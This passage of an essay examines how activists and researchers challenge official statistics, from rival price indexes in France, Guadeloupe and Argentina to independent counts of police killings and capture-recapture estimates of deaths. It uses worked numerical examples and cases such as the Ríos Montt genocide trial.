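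Whoever defines a category makes a political choice before anyone counts its members. Counting them shows how large the group is, which makes it harder to ignore. Demortain (2019), in *The politics of calculation*, notes that officials have trouble recognising a new problem until it appears in their standard tables, but also that national statistics have helped minorities to form a political identity. Statactivists call this affirmation. Its weakness is that people who share a label may never act together. Pilmis suspects the inventors of statactivism of the same optimism about labels, and asks whether they found a movement or gathered scattered practices under one name in the hope of creating one.

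### How weights set priorities

An indicator combines unlike things, and someone has to decide how much each of them counts. In a consumer price index, statisticians multiply each price rise by the share of spending that goes on the item, then add up the results. Suppose food goes up by 10 per cent, rent by 8 per cent and everything else by 1 per cent. Two households that divide their spending differently can then have different inflation rates.

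| | Price rise | Household A: share of spending | A: contribution to inflation | Household B: share of spending | B: contribution to inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 10% | 20% | 2.0 points | 35% | 3.5 points |
| Rent | 8% | 30% | 2.4 points | 40% | 3.2 points |
| Everything else | 1% | 50% | 0.5 points | 25% | 0.25 points |
| Inflation | | | 4.9% | | 6.95% |

If employers use A's index to set pay and raise everyone's wages by 4.9 per cent, household B can buy about 1.9 per cent less than before. The weights also affect government priorities. Suppose a government can afford to halve only one of the price rises. If it uses A's index, it should choose rent, which would lower inflation by 1.2 points, against 1.0 for food. It should choose food if it uses B's, because that would lower inflation by 1.75 points, against 1.6 for rent. The choices differ even though neither index contains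 an error. People who work to a number attend to whatever changes it, as police commanders do when they answer for crime counts. Similarly, a health-care algorithm selected different patients after researchers changed what it predicted.

### The union's index

French unions and employers used to negotiate the contents of the price index directly. Until the early 1950s, according to Desrosières, the unions based their case on a list of goods that a worker's family could not do without. Statisticians then began to survey what households bought, and the argument shifted to which households to survey.

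In the early 1970s the CGT, France's strongest union confederation, began to publish its own price index. The union complained that INSEE had built the official basket around middle-class habits. The complaint was not entirely fair, because for a long time the official index covered only households of manual workers and lower-level employees. The CGT kept INSEE's general method but changed the goods in the basket, which made the two figures easy to compare. Negotiators used both in wage talks, and journalists sometimes reported the union's figure. The CGT's index fell out of use from the late 1980s, and the union dropped it in the 1990s.

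The criticism was as valid as before, but it mattered less because inflation had fallen. If all the price rises in the table were a quarter as large, the gap between the two households would shrink from about 2 points to half a point, hardly enough to justify a strike. Unemployment had also become the more pressing worry. After France adopted the euro, people again accused the official index of failing to reflect their lives, and there were new proposals for separate indexes by occupation.

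### Prices and roadblocks in Guadeloupe

The CGT accepted that INSEE could measure prices. Critics in Guadeloupe, a French territory in the Caribbean, wanted to know why prices were so high. Fuel prices there, set under an official formula that few people understood, kept rising in the autumn of 2008 after the world oil price had begun to fall. Forty-nine organisations formed the LKP, an alliance against *pwofitasyon*, a Creole word for outrageous exploitation. In January 2009 they began a 44-day general strike.

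Didier and Bruno present what followed as a victory for numbers backed by force. They write that the LKP gained the upper hand by bringing its own price survey to the talks, that the government removed the minister in charge, and that it conceded almost everything after fires and attacks on shops. *The Shifting Legitimacies of Price Measurements* (Samuel, 2022) gives a less triumphant account. The worst unrest concerned a 200-euro bonus for low-paid workers. The minister, Yves Jégo, had brokered a deal for everyone earning up to 1.6 times the minimum wage, and the government disowned it. Protesters blocked roads and looted shopping centres, and a trade unionist was shot dead near a roadblock. Negotiators flew in from Paris, and INSEE's regional office gave both sides figures for costing each option. They settled on an earnings limit of 1.4 times the minimum wage, lower than in Jégo's deal,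 and the state paid its part largely by redirecting money already budgeted for a similar scheme.

In an earlier article, *Statistics and political violence*, Samuel (2014) had argued that quantification can replace violence, but can also accompany it or serve as its instrument. It accompanied violence in the bonus talks, although the figures came from the official statisticians.

The LKP used its own price lists mainly after the strike, in talks with supermarkets from March to May. Its members looked up prices on a mainland supermarket's website, added 10 per cent for transport, taxes and other costs, and treated anything above that as abuse. For example, a 250-gram pack of butter cost 1.49 euros on the mainland, so the LKP calculated a fair price of 1.64 euros. Three local supermarkets charged 2.29, 2.40 and 2.65 euros, which was 40 to 62 per cent above the LKP's fair price.

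This estimate was poor because it left out importers and wholesalers, who took much of the margin, and some shops ended up selling at a loss. Once the LKP understood this, it considered inviting the intermediaries too, but there were more than 300 of them and the talks stopped. By then the supermarkets had already agreed to binding price cuts on basic goods, partly because nobody had published better figures on their margins.

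INSEE published a much more careful comparison in July 2010, but it failed. A typical mainland basket cost 14.8 per cent more in Guadeloupe, while a typical Guadeloupean basket cost only 2.2 per cent less on the mainland. People buy more of what is cheap where they live, so each place looks more expensive when judged by the other's habits than by its own. To combine the two results, INSEE multiplied the price ratios, 1.148 and 1/0.978, and took the square root, which gives a gap of 8.3 per cent.

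Shoppers who had seen gaps of more than 50 per cent on supermarket shelves did not believe the average, which included rents and insurance, for which the difference was small or even negative. Civil servants in Guadeloupe also receive a 40 per cent supplement for the cost of living, and a gap of 15 per cent or less looked like an argument for cutting it. The president of the region, Victorin Lurel, accused INSEE of publishing studies "on the sly" to undermine past social gains.

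Officials and journalists came to prefer individual prices. A Senate report noted that Nesquik chocolate powder cost 128 per cent more in Guadeloupe than on the mainland. Lurel, by then minister for the overseas territories, used the same example to present a law that let the authorities regulate basic prices and break up dominant firms. He quoted only the food figures from INSEE's study. Extreme prices suit an accusation of abuse, but they are a bad guide to the cost of living because anyone can pick the item with the largest price gap. The strike's other gains were uneven. More than two years later, Valy-Plaisant's *Guadeloupe, bilan d'un conflit* found that the authorities and employers had not kept some of their commitments.

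### Argentina's two disputes

Critics of Argentina's price index have challenged its prices and, nearly twenty years later, its weights. The first dispute began in January 2007, when the government took control of INDEC, the national statistics institute. On 5 February, INDEC announced its first monthly figure after the takeover, setting off what Lury and Gross describe in *The downs and ups of the consumer price index in Argentina* as a political, legal and technical controversy.

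Alberto Cavallo, an economist at MIT, tested the official figures against prices from the internet. As *Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo 2013) explains, software recorded the price of each product on the websites of large supermarkets every day from October 2007 to March 2011. For each category, such as milk, Cavallo averaged the daily price changes and linked them into a series. He then combined the categories using the official weights. Because he had accepted the government's priorities, officials could not blame the result on a different basket.

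Online prices rose by an average of 20.14 per cent a year, against 8.38 per cent in the official figures for the same kinds of goods. Web prices might be a bad measure of inflation, so Cavallo made the same comparison in four other countries. In Chile he found 3.00 per cent online and 3.19 per cent officially, and in Venezuela 27.43 and 29.38. The two measures also matched closely in Brazil and Colombia, at least on average. This comparison is the strongest part of the study, because a fault in the method should have shown up in those countries too.

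Didier and Bruno explain the Argentine gap by saying that the government held down only the prices its statisticians collected. That would be a clear case of officials managing an indicator instead of the condition it stands for. But Cavallo still found a large gap when he built an index entirely from goods under price controls. Selective controls therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and he concluded that the evidence supported the widespread suspicion of manipulation.

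The choice of price data also affected poverty figures, because officials use food prices to draw the poverty line. Using online prices raised the estimated poverty rate for early 2011 from 9.9 to 25.9 per cent. This estimate is rougher than the inflation figures, since Cavallo's main index covered only one supermarket chain in one city and just under half of the official basket.

Others adopted the method or its results. An Argentine team that included university economists built its own online index, which Ramírez Muñoz de Toro, Uriarte and colleagues describe in *Measuring inflation in Argentina*. In 2012 *The Economist* stopped printing INDEC's figures and used those of PriceStats, a company linked to the MIT project. The government still did not correct its index quickly. *Battles over numbers* (Daniel and Lanata Briones, 2019) follows the conflict until 2015, and officials declared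 a national statistical emergency only after a change of government.

The current dispute is about weights. President Javier Milei's government postponed a new INDEC index that gives services a larger share. By August 2026 the institute's workers were complaining that the index had been blocked for 184 days (El Ancasti, *Trabajadores del INDEC cuestionan al Gobierno por frenar el nuevo cálculo*). Qualy analysts estimated that cumulative inflation since December 2023 would have been 344.3 per cent under the new method, 15.5 points more than the official figure (El Ancasti, *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado*). The headline of Carrillo's *La inflación acumulada con Milei sería 15 puntos mayor* (2026) presents the postponement as an intervention in the index, which recalls 2007.

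The comparison exaggerates the gap. A price level that has risen by 344.3 per cent is only 3.6 per cent higher than one that has risen by 328.8 per cent. In the earlier dispute, Cavallo's index had more than doubled while the official one had grown by 35 per cent, so his was almost 50 per cent higher. Still, the reason for the delay is a bad one. Ámbito's *INDEC* reports that in September 2026 a government spokesman conceded that the index needed updating but ruled out an update because an election year was approaching. In August the cabinet chief had called the index "robust", according to Diario Jornada's *Santilli defendió la metodología del INdEC para medir la inflación* (2026).

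### Counting deaths at France Télécom

Trade unionists at France Télécom, the former state telephone company now called Orange, had no official indicator to correct. From 2006 its directors carried out a plan for 22,000 of roughly 120,000 employees to leave and 10,000 to change jobs. Rocca gives these figures in *Harcèlement moral institutionnel à France Télécom* and reports 35 suicides among the staff in 2008 and 2009. The unionists began to list the deaths. Didier and Bruno observe that this took little statistical skill, but somebody had to find the families, understand what had happened and decide whether work had played a part.

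The total alone did not show that employees were killing themselves unusually often. Thirty-five deaths in two years among 120,000 people is about 15 per 100,000 a year, and the rate for the whole French population was then around 16 or 17. That benchmark is crude because it includes people who are too old or too ill to work. But a defender of the company could have used it, and the unions' case depended on connecting particular deaths with how managers had treated people.

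The union SUD filed a criminal complaint in December 2009. According to ETUI's *France Télécom 'They really threw a spanner in the works'* (2023), the investigation took four years and dropped the most serious charges, including manslaughter. It retained 39 cases: 19 suicides, 12 attempted suicides and 8 cases of symptoms of depression. In December 2019 a Paris court convicted the company and several former directors of harassment. The company did not appeal, according to CGT FAPT's *Procès France Télécom/Orange* (2025), but the directors took their case to France's highest criminal court.

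They lost on 21 January 2025, when the Cour de cassation (2025) held that where managers' conduct aims to worsen working conditions, prosecutors need not identify each victim or show that the managers dealt directly with the employees. The court's press release, *Reconnaissance du harcèlement moral institutionnel* (2025), calls the offence "institutional" harassment, meaning harm resulting from a policy that a company's directors knowingly pursue. Solidaires' *Harcèlement moral* (2025), a statement by the union federation to which SUD belongs, reports that the heaviest sentences were a year in prison, which the appeal court had suspended.

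The offence rests on the policy and on what the directors knew, so proving it did not require a particular number of deaths. The unions' list mattered earlier, when it made it difficult to treat each suicide as a private tragedy. The Rambachs had tried to do roughly the same for freelancers, but in this case a court could act on the result.

### Inequality, unemployment and the top 1 per cent

Two French groups tried to replace official indicators with better ones without such an institution behind them. In 2002 a network of activists launched the BIP 40, an index of inequality and poverty whose name reverses PIB, the French abbreviation for gross domestic product, and borrows its number from the CAC 40 share index. It combined 58 statistical series on work, income, housing, education, health and justice. The aim was sensible, since a poverty rate based on income alone misses much of what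 makes people poor. But opponents can always dispute the weights in such an index, because no survey can settle how much prison matters relative to housing. A price index avoids this problem because its weights for items such as food and rent can be based on household budgets.

Politicians and the main news organisations made little use of the BIP 40, and publication seems to have stopped around 2005. It did have some effect inside official statistics. Pilmis reports Pierre Concialdi's view that the index spurred INSEE to publish an indicator of job quality. It also helped lead to a working group on living standards and inequality at the national council where statisticians and users of their figures discuss what to measure. The CGT was important in those discussions because it had a branch among the statisticians and could speak as both expert and activist.

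The second group, ACDC (the French initials for "other unemployment figures"), appeared in spring 2007 during a fierce dispute over the official rate. It argued that there was no true figure, because no clear line separates unemployment from very short contracts, unwanted part-time work and other kinds of insecurity. Most other critics accused the government of hiding the true figure. ACDC proposed a few indicators to cover this range, and estimated how many people were either unemployed or in inadequate employment. This was probably the most thoughtful contribution to the dispute, but it changed little at the time. Desrosières thought it too bold for a public used to dividing people into the employed and the unemployed. Like the BIP 40, ACDC depended on volunteers, who ran out of energy when no university or public body took over the work.

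A simpler change to the study of income had far more success. Researchers had usually divided the population into tenths, but Thomas Piketty and several American economists looked separately at the richest hundredth and at still smaller groups within it. This matters because the average for a whole tenth can hide how unevenly its members gain. If the top tenth of a village is ten people, nine earning 100,000 euros each and one earning 300,000, their average income is 120,000. If the richest person's income triples, the average rises to 180,000, so the top tenth appears to be 50 per cent richer although nine of the ten have gained nothing.

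Protesters at Occupy Wall Street in 2011 turned the finding into "We are the 99%". The slogan put nearly everyone in one category, including people who earned many times more than others in it. This breadth helped the slogan spread, but the slogan was also vague about what people in the category should demand. Desrosières counts the measure as a success because people adopted it, which is a lower standard than a fall in inequality.

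### Why some rival numbers succeed

Desrosières concluded that a new number needs more than a sound criticism behind it to be adopted. People must regard the institution supplying the data as legitimate, the innovators need allies to spread the number, and the number must suit a way of understanding and organising society that already exists or is taking shape. These conditions do not favour critics in particular. He also applied them to the Shanghai ranking of universities, which began in 2003 and spread quickly because it suited governments that already believed in competition.

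The CGT's index best supports his account, because its producer and method stayed much the same while the circumstances changed. The index did well when inflation dominated wage talks and faded when inflation fell. ACDC and the BIP 40 also fit his account, because both lacked an institution to keep them going. The BIP 40 drew on existing statistics, so respectable data were evidently not enough to make politicians use it.

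Guadeloupe is harder to explain. INSEE had legitimacy and the better method, yet the public rejected its average, while the LKP got price cuts with a calculation that its own members later found to be wrong. Guadeloupeans probably considered the LKP the more legitimate producer of figures, and its figures probably matched what they saw in shops. But this implies that legitimacy depends on the audience, and that an inaccurate number can meet the conditions as easily as an accurate one.

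Desrosières's account also understates the importance of being able to force a decision. Cavallo's index had the backing of a respected university, influential users and a result that matched Argentines' experience, yet the government kept publishing its own figures for years. The LKP, by contrast, had a general strike, and the unionists at France Télécom eventually had a criminal court. Allies such as strikers and courts can punish an institution for ignoring a number, which newspapers and sympathetic economists often cannot do.

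Another weakness of the condition about fit is that it is much easier to recognise afterwards. If ACDC's figures had caught on, their success could have been explained by the spread of insecure work, which was as real in 2007 as the public's attachment to a single unemployment rate. INSEE now publishes the size of a "halo" around unemployment, meaning people who want a job but do not meet the full definition, so ACDC's idea may have been early rather than unsuitable.

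## Counting what authorities leave uncounted

The makers of rival indicators usually rework official figures. Sometimes no such figures exist, and critics have to find the cases one by one, as the unionists did at France Télécom. Activists count border deaths and feminicides (killings of women because they are women) this way. The best-documented example is the counting of killings by police in the United States. LAist's *USC Project Tracks Police Killings Across The US* quotes the sociologist Brian Finch, who wondered how many there were each year and found that "we simply don't know."

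The journalist D. Brian Burghart had begun to fill the gap in 2013 with a database called Fatal Encounters. According to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Police Homicides in the United States*, he used public-records requests to police departments, searches of published sources, tips from the public, and official data that helped identify the dead. He also worked backwards to include deaths as far back as 2000.

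Mapping Police Violence, which Campaign Zero launched in 2015, relies much more on the press. Google Alerts find articles about police violence, and software removes duplicates and irrelevant pieces. One researcher then enters each death and another checks the entry. The project tries to wait two weeks before it publishes a case, because the first accounts often come only from the police. It has not usually filed records requests, so if no reporter looked for a witness, the database will lack that witness's account too.

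### Why the official counts fall short

Federal agencies have tried to count these deaths in several ways. The FBI collects monthly homicide reports that police departments submit voluntarily. From 2003 to 2014, the Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) asked a coordinator in each state to report deaths during arrests. Health officials count them from death certificates. For 2009, Fatal Encounters lists 1,157 deaths, the FBI 414 and the BJS 496. The USC researchers, who worked with Burghart, blamed the gap on departments that reported nothing or left out cases, and said it was not simply a matter of definition.

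The FBI's narrower definition explains part of the gap. In *An Examination of Supplementary Homicide Reports and Fatal Encounters Data*, Dirlam (2025) reviewed the case descriptions for 170 large cities and found that 29 per cent of the deaths in Fatal Encounters fell outside the FBI's definition, which covers people whom police killed intentionally. The excluded deaths included accidents and suicides in front of officers. Without them, Fatal Encounters still had 1,259 deaths for 2011 to 2013, while the FBI had 685. Taking 29 per cent off the national figure for 2009 would leave about 820 deaths, roughly twice the FBI's number, so most of the gap would remain.

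Fatal Encounters also misses killings. For 2001 to 2003 its recoded total is 784, lower than the FBI's 809, even though a third of the monthly reports to the FBI were missing. Burghart reconstructed those years a decade later, and newspapers had put less of their reporting from that period online. The USC researchers called his database nearly complete and saw a general rise in killings after 2000, but some of that rise must be due to later killings being easier to find with a search engine.

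Gaps in reporting also distort the official trend. Florida stopped sending its reports to the FBI in 1997, and New York stopped identifying police killings in its reports in 2006. In the raw FBI figures for the 170 cities, police killings fell by nearly a quarter between the early 1980s and the early 2010s. When Dirlam statistically estimated the figures for the missing months, the fall was only 4 per cent.

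Death certificates undercount deaths caused by police for a different reason. A coroner or medical examiner has to write that police were involved, and often doesn't. In *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017) compared certificates for 2015 with The Counted, a list that *The Guardian* compiled from news reports. They estimated that the certificates missed 55 per cent of the deaths. Omissions were far more common in poorer counties and when police had used something other than a gun, such as a Taser. *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* found that a similar share, 55.5 per cent, was missing between 1980 and 2018.

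In many California counties the sheriff is also the coroner, so the head of a police force oversees the office that classifies the deaths his deputies cause. An analysis of California data from 2000 to 2018, reported by ScienceBlog, found significantly more undercounting in these counties than in those that separate the two jobs. In *New public database offers fresh insight on officer-involved homicides, nationally and locally*, Key quotes Finch on two San Joaquin County officials who said when they resigned that the sheriff's department had pressed them to report deaths as unrelated to law enforcement. Feldman and colleagues found no significant difference nationally between coroners and medical examiners. This does not contradict the California result, because many coroners in other states are not sheriffs.

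### The counts in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Justice Statistics gave up its count of arrest-related deaths after concluding that it was capturing only about half of them. According to the National Academies' *Data on Deaths and Deaths in Custody* (2025), the bureau then tried its critics' method. From June to August 2015, its staff searched the press and found 386 possible arrest-related deaths, then asked police and coroners about them. Police agencies confirmed 296 and reported 48 more. The press search had missed about one in seven of the deaths that agencies acknowledged, which suggests that lists made only from news reports are incomplete.

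The first Trump administration dropped the plan to extend this, saying it would burden police, and the Justice Department moved the job of counting deaths in custody from the Bureau of Justice Statistics to an office that awards grants. The Marshall Project's *Why Doesn't the U.S. Government Know How Many People Die in Custody?* (2025) examined about 25,000 of the new office's records, which someone had posted online unredacted. At least 681 deaths were missing. The records listed George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis officer murdered in 2020, under a category for people killed by other civilians. More than two-thirds of the Virginia records gave the dead person's name as "Decedent". When reporters checked the records for three states against a university's list of prisoners who had died, 62 per cent of the names matched, compared with 96 per cent when the bureau kept the records. The law lets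 the department withhold grant money from states that fail to report, but the department has never done so.

According to NCJA, a Senate subcommittee had already used a non-profit group's public database to identify 649 arrest-related deaths from the 2021 financial year that were missing from federal records. The BJS still publishes *Federal Deaths in Custody and During Arrest*, which covers only federal agencies, but it has no plans to resume the state and local count.

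The FBI began collecting separate data on the use of force in 2019. HSToday reported that the FBI will publish totals only when participating agencies employ at least 80 per cent of all officers. Their share in 2025 was 78 per cent, according to USAFacts' *What FBI data says about law enforcement use-of-force*. The public can learn that about 30 per cent of the recorded incidents ended in a death, but not how many incidents there were. Because participation is voluntary, departments can keep the totals unpublished by not taking part.

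Independent counts of police killings depend on a few people doing distressing work, and several have ended. *The Guardian* stopped after 2016, Fatal Encounters after 2021 and *The Washington Post*, which counted fatal shootings, after 2024. Two remaining databases are both called Mapping Police Violence. One belongs to Campaign Zero and the other to Samuel Sinyangwe, who led the original project there. Campaign Zero's *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026) gives 1,314 killings for 2025 and 1,383 for 2024. Davis Vanguard's *Mapping Police Violence* (2026) reports 1,201 for 2025 and 1,271 for 2024 from Sinyangwe's database.

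The two counts differ by 113 deaths in one year and 112 in the other, which suggests different counting rules more than different levels of care. Both series fall by about 5 per cent, so either can be used for the trend, but combining Sinyangwe's figure for 2024 with Campaign Zero's for 2025 would show a rise of 3 per cent. Totals also grow as late reports come in, so the fall in 2025 may shrink. Campaign Zero's *Mapping Police Violence*, for example, first put the 2024 total at 1,365. Sinyangwe's Mapping Police Violence had recorded at least 712 killings in 2026 by 18 August.

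Shootings by immigration agents have created a new gap in counts of police violence. States Newsroom's *Fatal police violence may have declined for the first time in years* (2026) reports that Campaign Zero's figures leave out deaths during immigration enforcement, although the group's published definition covers federal agents. Mascia, Brownlee and Sasani's *Federal Immigration Agent Shootings Tracker* lists these shootings separately. CBS News' *Innocent bystander shot by police is one of dozens of cases nationwide* (July 2026) counted bystanders shot by police and found more than 50 cases in police records, video, court papers and local news.

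### What a definition decides

Lists of killings by police differ in which deaths they count. The table shows how three sets of rules treat the same kinds of death.

| How the person died | Fatal Encounters | *The Washington Post* | Campaign Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot by an on-duty officer | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Restrained by police, as George Floyd was | Counted | Not counted | Counted |
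| Shot by an off-duty officer | Counted | Not counted | Counted |
| Crashed while fleeing police | Counted | Not counted | Only if police directly caused the crash |
| Suicide in front of officers | Counted | Not counted | Not counted |

None of the choices in the table is neutral. The Washington Post counted only deaths in circumstances close to those of the 2014 killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. That rule was easy to apply, but it excluded Floyd. Burghart's broad rule is useful for studying police chases, but his total is higher than the number of people officers killed on purpose.

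A database's rules for what to count can also change while its name stays the same. In 2019 the criminologist Justin Nix and a colleague disputed 91 cases that Mapping Police Violence had listed as police killings of unarmed Black people. Some of the people had crashed while fleeing, some had died in prison, and 26 had been holding a toy gun or something that looked like a weapon. When Nix checked again in April 2024, 56 of the 91 remained, according to his *A Modified Definition of Police Violence*. The database had removed all the crashes and prison deaths but kept the toy-gun cases. A study using the older data had linked killings of unarmed Black people to worse mental health among Black Americans, but its key result lost statistical significance once the 91 cases were corrected, according to Nix's page *Officer-involved shootings*.

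Definitions of "unarmed" vary even more than definitions of "killed". Campaign Zero puts the unarmed share for 2025 at about 22 per cent, which would be nearly 290 people, while Sinyangwe's report gives 98. Campaign Zero's figure includes people holding toy weapons or household objects, bystanders, and drivers whom police deliberately hit with a car. Readers may find each of these choices reasonable, but a headline that gives the total without stating them can still mislead.

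Figures by race are firmer, though incomplete. Campaign Zero calculates that police killed Black residents at a rate of 0.75 per 100,000 in 2025, 2.6 times the rate of 0.29 for white residents. It assigns 1,134 of the people killed to racial groups. The rates leave out the other 180, presumably because no report gave their race.

### Los Angeles and Rio de Janeiro

An accurate count of people killed by police can still describe them in the police's own terms. The FBI's category for these deaths is "felon killed by police", which assumes that the person was guilty of a serious crime, though no court will ever try the case. In *The conundrum of police officer-involved homicides*, Currie, Paris and colleagues (2016) compared four data sets on police killings in Los Angeles County, looking at what the terms meant, how detailed and extensive the records were, and how open the agencies had been.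 They warned that such data can "reify certain assumptions about the world and extend regimes of power."

They also held an event where residents examined the data sets and proposed other ways to use them. As Olojo recounts, participants found errors in federal data and worked to make community records easier to search. They also looked up victims' social media profiles to learn how these people had lived and who mourned them. Such profiles add personal details that a table leaves out, but they cannot correct an undercount, and families may not want strangers to collect them.

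Local journalists widened the count to include people who survived police shootings, whom databases of deaths leave out. WRVO's *In Los Angeles, Piecing Together The Numbers On Police Shootings* (2015) reports that on-duty officers in Los Angeles County shot 375 people between 2010 and 2014. Whether someone survives a shooting depends partly on the nearest hospital, so deaths are an imperfect measure of how often officers use deadly force.

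In Rio de Janeiro, Fogo Cruzado ("crossfire") counts shootings whether or not they hit anyone. The journalist Cecília Olliveira had been reporting on stray bullets and couldn't find an official figure for gunfire. Amnesty International's Brazilian branch launched her project as a phone app in 2016, and it has since spread to other Brazilian cities. Residents report shots through the app, and staff check the reports against other sources, including the press and the police, before adding a shooting to the database. The state publishes how many people its police kill, but that figure doesn't include gun battles in which nobody dies, even if they close a school.

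People have an immediate reason to contribute, because the alerts tell them which streets to avoid. But the count depends on who has the app and who dares to use it. In a neighbourhood where an armed group punishes informers, the map may show few shootings because residents are afraid to report them. Recorded shootings can also rise only because more people have joined, much as killings seemed to rise in Fatal Encounters when more newspapers went online.

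### The same list in other hands

Once a count is public, people on the other side of the debate can use it too, sometimes fairly. One fair example is *Fatal Police Shootings and Race* (VerBruggen, 2022), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute that used the *Post*'s database to challenge exaggerated beliefs about police violence. In one survey, more than a third of liberal respondents thought that police killed about 1,000 or more unarmed Black people a year. The database recorded about 22 confirmed fatal shootings of unarmed Black people a year. VerBruggen thanked the people who had compiled such lists, and noted that Black people made up 34 per cent of the unarmed people shot dead, a higher share than among all those shot dead.

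A 2019 paper in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, went much further and was wrong. In *Officer characteristics and racial disparities in fatal officer-involved shootings*, David Johnson and colleagues drew 917 fatal shootings from 2015 from the *Post* and *Guardian* databases and asked police departments for the officers' race. They reported no anti-Black disparity and concluded that white officers were no more likely than others to shoot members of minorities. Heather Mac Donald of the Manhattan Institute cited the paper in testimony to Congress that September, and again in *The Wall Street Journal* in June 2020, after Floyd's murder.

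The databases contain only people whom police shot. A researcher can use them to calculate the chance that a person was Black, given that police shot the person. The claim about bias concerns the reverse, the chance that police shoot someone, given that the person is Black, which can be very different. To calculate it, a researcher also needs to know how many people of each race the officers encountered, including those they did not shoot.

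| | White officers | Other officers |
|---|---|---|
| White people encountered | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Black people encountered | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| White people shot | 18 | 10 |
| Black people shot | 10 | 10 |
| Black share of people shot | 36% | 50% |
| Chance that officers shoot a white person they encounter | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that officers shoot a Black person they encounter | 1.0% | 0.2% |

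In this example, white officers are five times as likely to shoot a Black person they meet as a white one, while other officers treat both groups alike. But Black people make up a smaller share of the people shot by white officers than of those shot by other officers, because white officers meet fewer Black people. Researchers who had data only on the people shot would therefore suspect the other officers of bias instead of the white officers.

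Dean Knox and Jonathan Mummolo, who had also studied the people missing from police stop records, pointed out the error in *PNAS*. The paper's writers first corrected their description of the result, then retracted the paper in July 2020. They stood by their data but said they had described their inferences carelessly and that people kept misusing the work. Nix accepted similar criticism of a paper he had published with colleagues in 2017.

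Researchers can add encounters to the data in some places. VerBruggen describes a study of emergency calls in one unnamed city, including those that ended without gunfire. White officers there fired their guns several times as often as Black officers when dispatched to heavily Black neighbourhoods. No comparable record exists for the whole country, so a national list of deaths cannot settle the argument about bias in either direction.

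### Estimating the deaths on neither list

Even a good list misses deaths, and by definition nobody can count the missing ones. Statisticians can estimate them from the overlap between two lists, a method known as capture–recapture or multiple systems estimation. If the first list has n1 names, the second has n2, and m names are on both, the estimated total is

N = n1 × n2 / m

The fraction m/n1 is the share of deaths on the first list that are also on the second. If the second list is as likely to include a death on the first list as any other death, it should contain the same share of all deaths, so n2/N = m/n1, which rearranges to give the formula. For lists of a given size, a smaller overlap means that more deaths are on neither list.

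Feldman and colleagues did this for 2015. *The Guardian* had recorded 1,086 deaths that fitted their definition, death certificates identified 523, and 487 appeared in both sources. Multiplying 1,086 by 523 and dividing by 487 gives an estimated total of 1,166 deaths, including 44 in neither source. *The Guardian* had therefore found about 93 per cent of that total.

The method assumes that being on one list makes a death neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This is often false. Reporters and coroners both learn of many deaths from the police, so a death that a department conceals may appear on neither list. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may be too low for this reason. The error is probably small in their case because one list was nearly complete. If the number of deaths missing from both lists were three times their estimate, the total would rise by only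 88.

Suppose that 2,000 people die in a war and two lists each record some of the deaths. Five hundred die where deaths are visible, perhaps in towns with a newspaper and a human rights office, and each of these deaths has a 60 per cent chance of appearing on each list. The other 1,500 people die in remote villages, where the chance is 10 per cent. Within each group, a death's chance of appearing on one list doesn't depend on whether it appears on the other.

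| | True deaths | Names on each list | Names on both | Estimate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible deaths | 500 | 300 | 180 | 500 |
| Hidden deaths | 1,500 | 150 | 15 | 1,500 |
| Everyone together | 2,000 | 450 | 195 | about 1,038 |

The combined estimate is only about half the true total. The two lists contain 705 different people, and the formula adds 333 when 1,295 are missing. It adds too few because most of the deaths on both lists are the visible ones, and this overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are.

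Splitting the data solves the problem in the table because each group's estimate is correct by itself. In practice, analysts can only split by something the lists record, such as district or month, and hope that it separates visible deaths from hidden ones. Chance also affects the estimates more when groups are smaller. If the lists happened to share 12 names from the hidden group instead of 15, the group's estimate would be 1,875, and with 18 it would be 1,250.

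A third list can reveal the dependence. Suppose it has the same chances of including each kind of death as the first two. On average, 43 per cent of the names on the first list are also on the second, but among names on both the first and third lists, the figure is 56 per cent. If every death had the same chance of being found, the two percentages would be equal. A standard model that allows for a link between each pair of lists puts the total at about 1,730, which is much closer to 2,000 but still too low. Adding more lists will not reveal deaths that had no chance of appearing on any of them.

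Missed matches push the estimate the other way. If analysts miss 15 of the 195 shared names because the spellings differ, the combined estimate rises from 1,038 to 1,125. The two errors can partly cancel, so a plausible total doesn't prove that the method worked.

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit organisation of statisticians, uses this method to study mass violence. Its director, Megan Price, explains in HRDAG's *Dr. Megan Price Explores Fact Finding in a Failed State* how the group came to work on American police. The BJS had estimated the number of deaths in police custody from two federal lists. Kristian Lum and Patrick Ball of HRDAG replied with a memo on how the estimate would change if the lists were not independent. Feldman and colleagues later used their approach to calculate an upper limit, based on the dependence between lists of killings in Syria.

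### The trial of Efraín Ríos Montt

HRDAG's methods were tested in court in 2013, when Ball testified at the trial of Efraín Ríos Montt for genocide against the Maya. Ríos Montt, a general, had ruled Guatemala in 1982 and 1983, during a long war between the army and left-wing guerrillas. Ball and his colleagues had earlier helped the country's truth commission estimate that more than 200,000 people were killed or disappeared in the war. Ball had faced hostile questioning before, when Slobodan Milošević, the former Yugoslav president, cross-examined him in person.

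Genocide means trying to destroy a group as such, so a high death toll alone did not prove it. The defence argued that the war had been violent for everyone. Ball presented the comparison that the *PNAS* paper lacked, each group's risk of death. The army was between five and eight times as likely to kill Maya as to kill non-Maya people in the same area. Showing that most of the dead were Maya would not have answered the defence, because in a district where nine in ten people are Maya, indiscriminate killing would also produce about nine Maya victims in every ten.

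Comparing neighbours rules out the explanation that the Maya simply lived where the fighting was worst. It does not rule out others. For example, soldiers might have killed people they suspected of helping the guerrillas, and suspected Maya more often. The ratio was consistent with genocide, but the judges needed other evidence to establish what Ríos Montt had intended. Price says the judges cited the statistics in their ruling as confirmation of survivors' testimony.

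On 10 May 2013 the court found Ríos Montt guilty and sentenced him to 80 years in prison. Ten days later Guatemala's Constitutional Court annulled the verdict on procedural grounds. He died in 2018, before a second trial had finished.

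## Machine learning as a way to examine institutions

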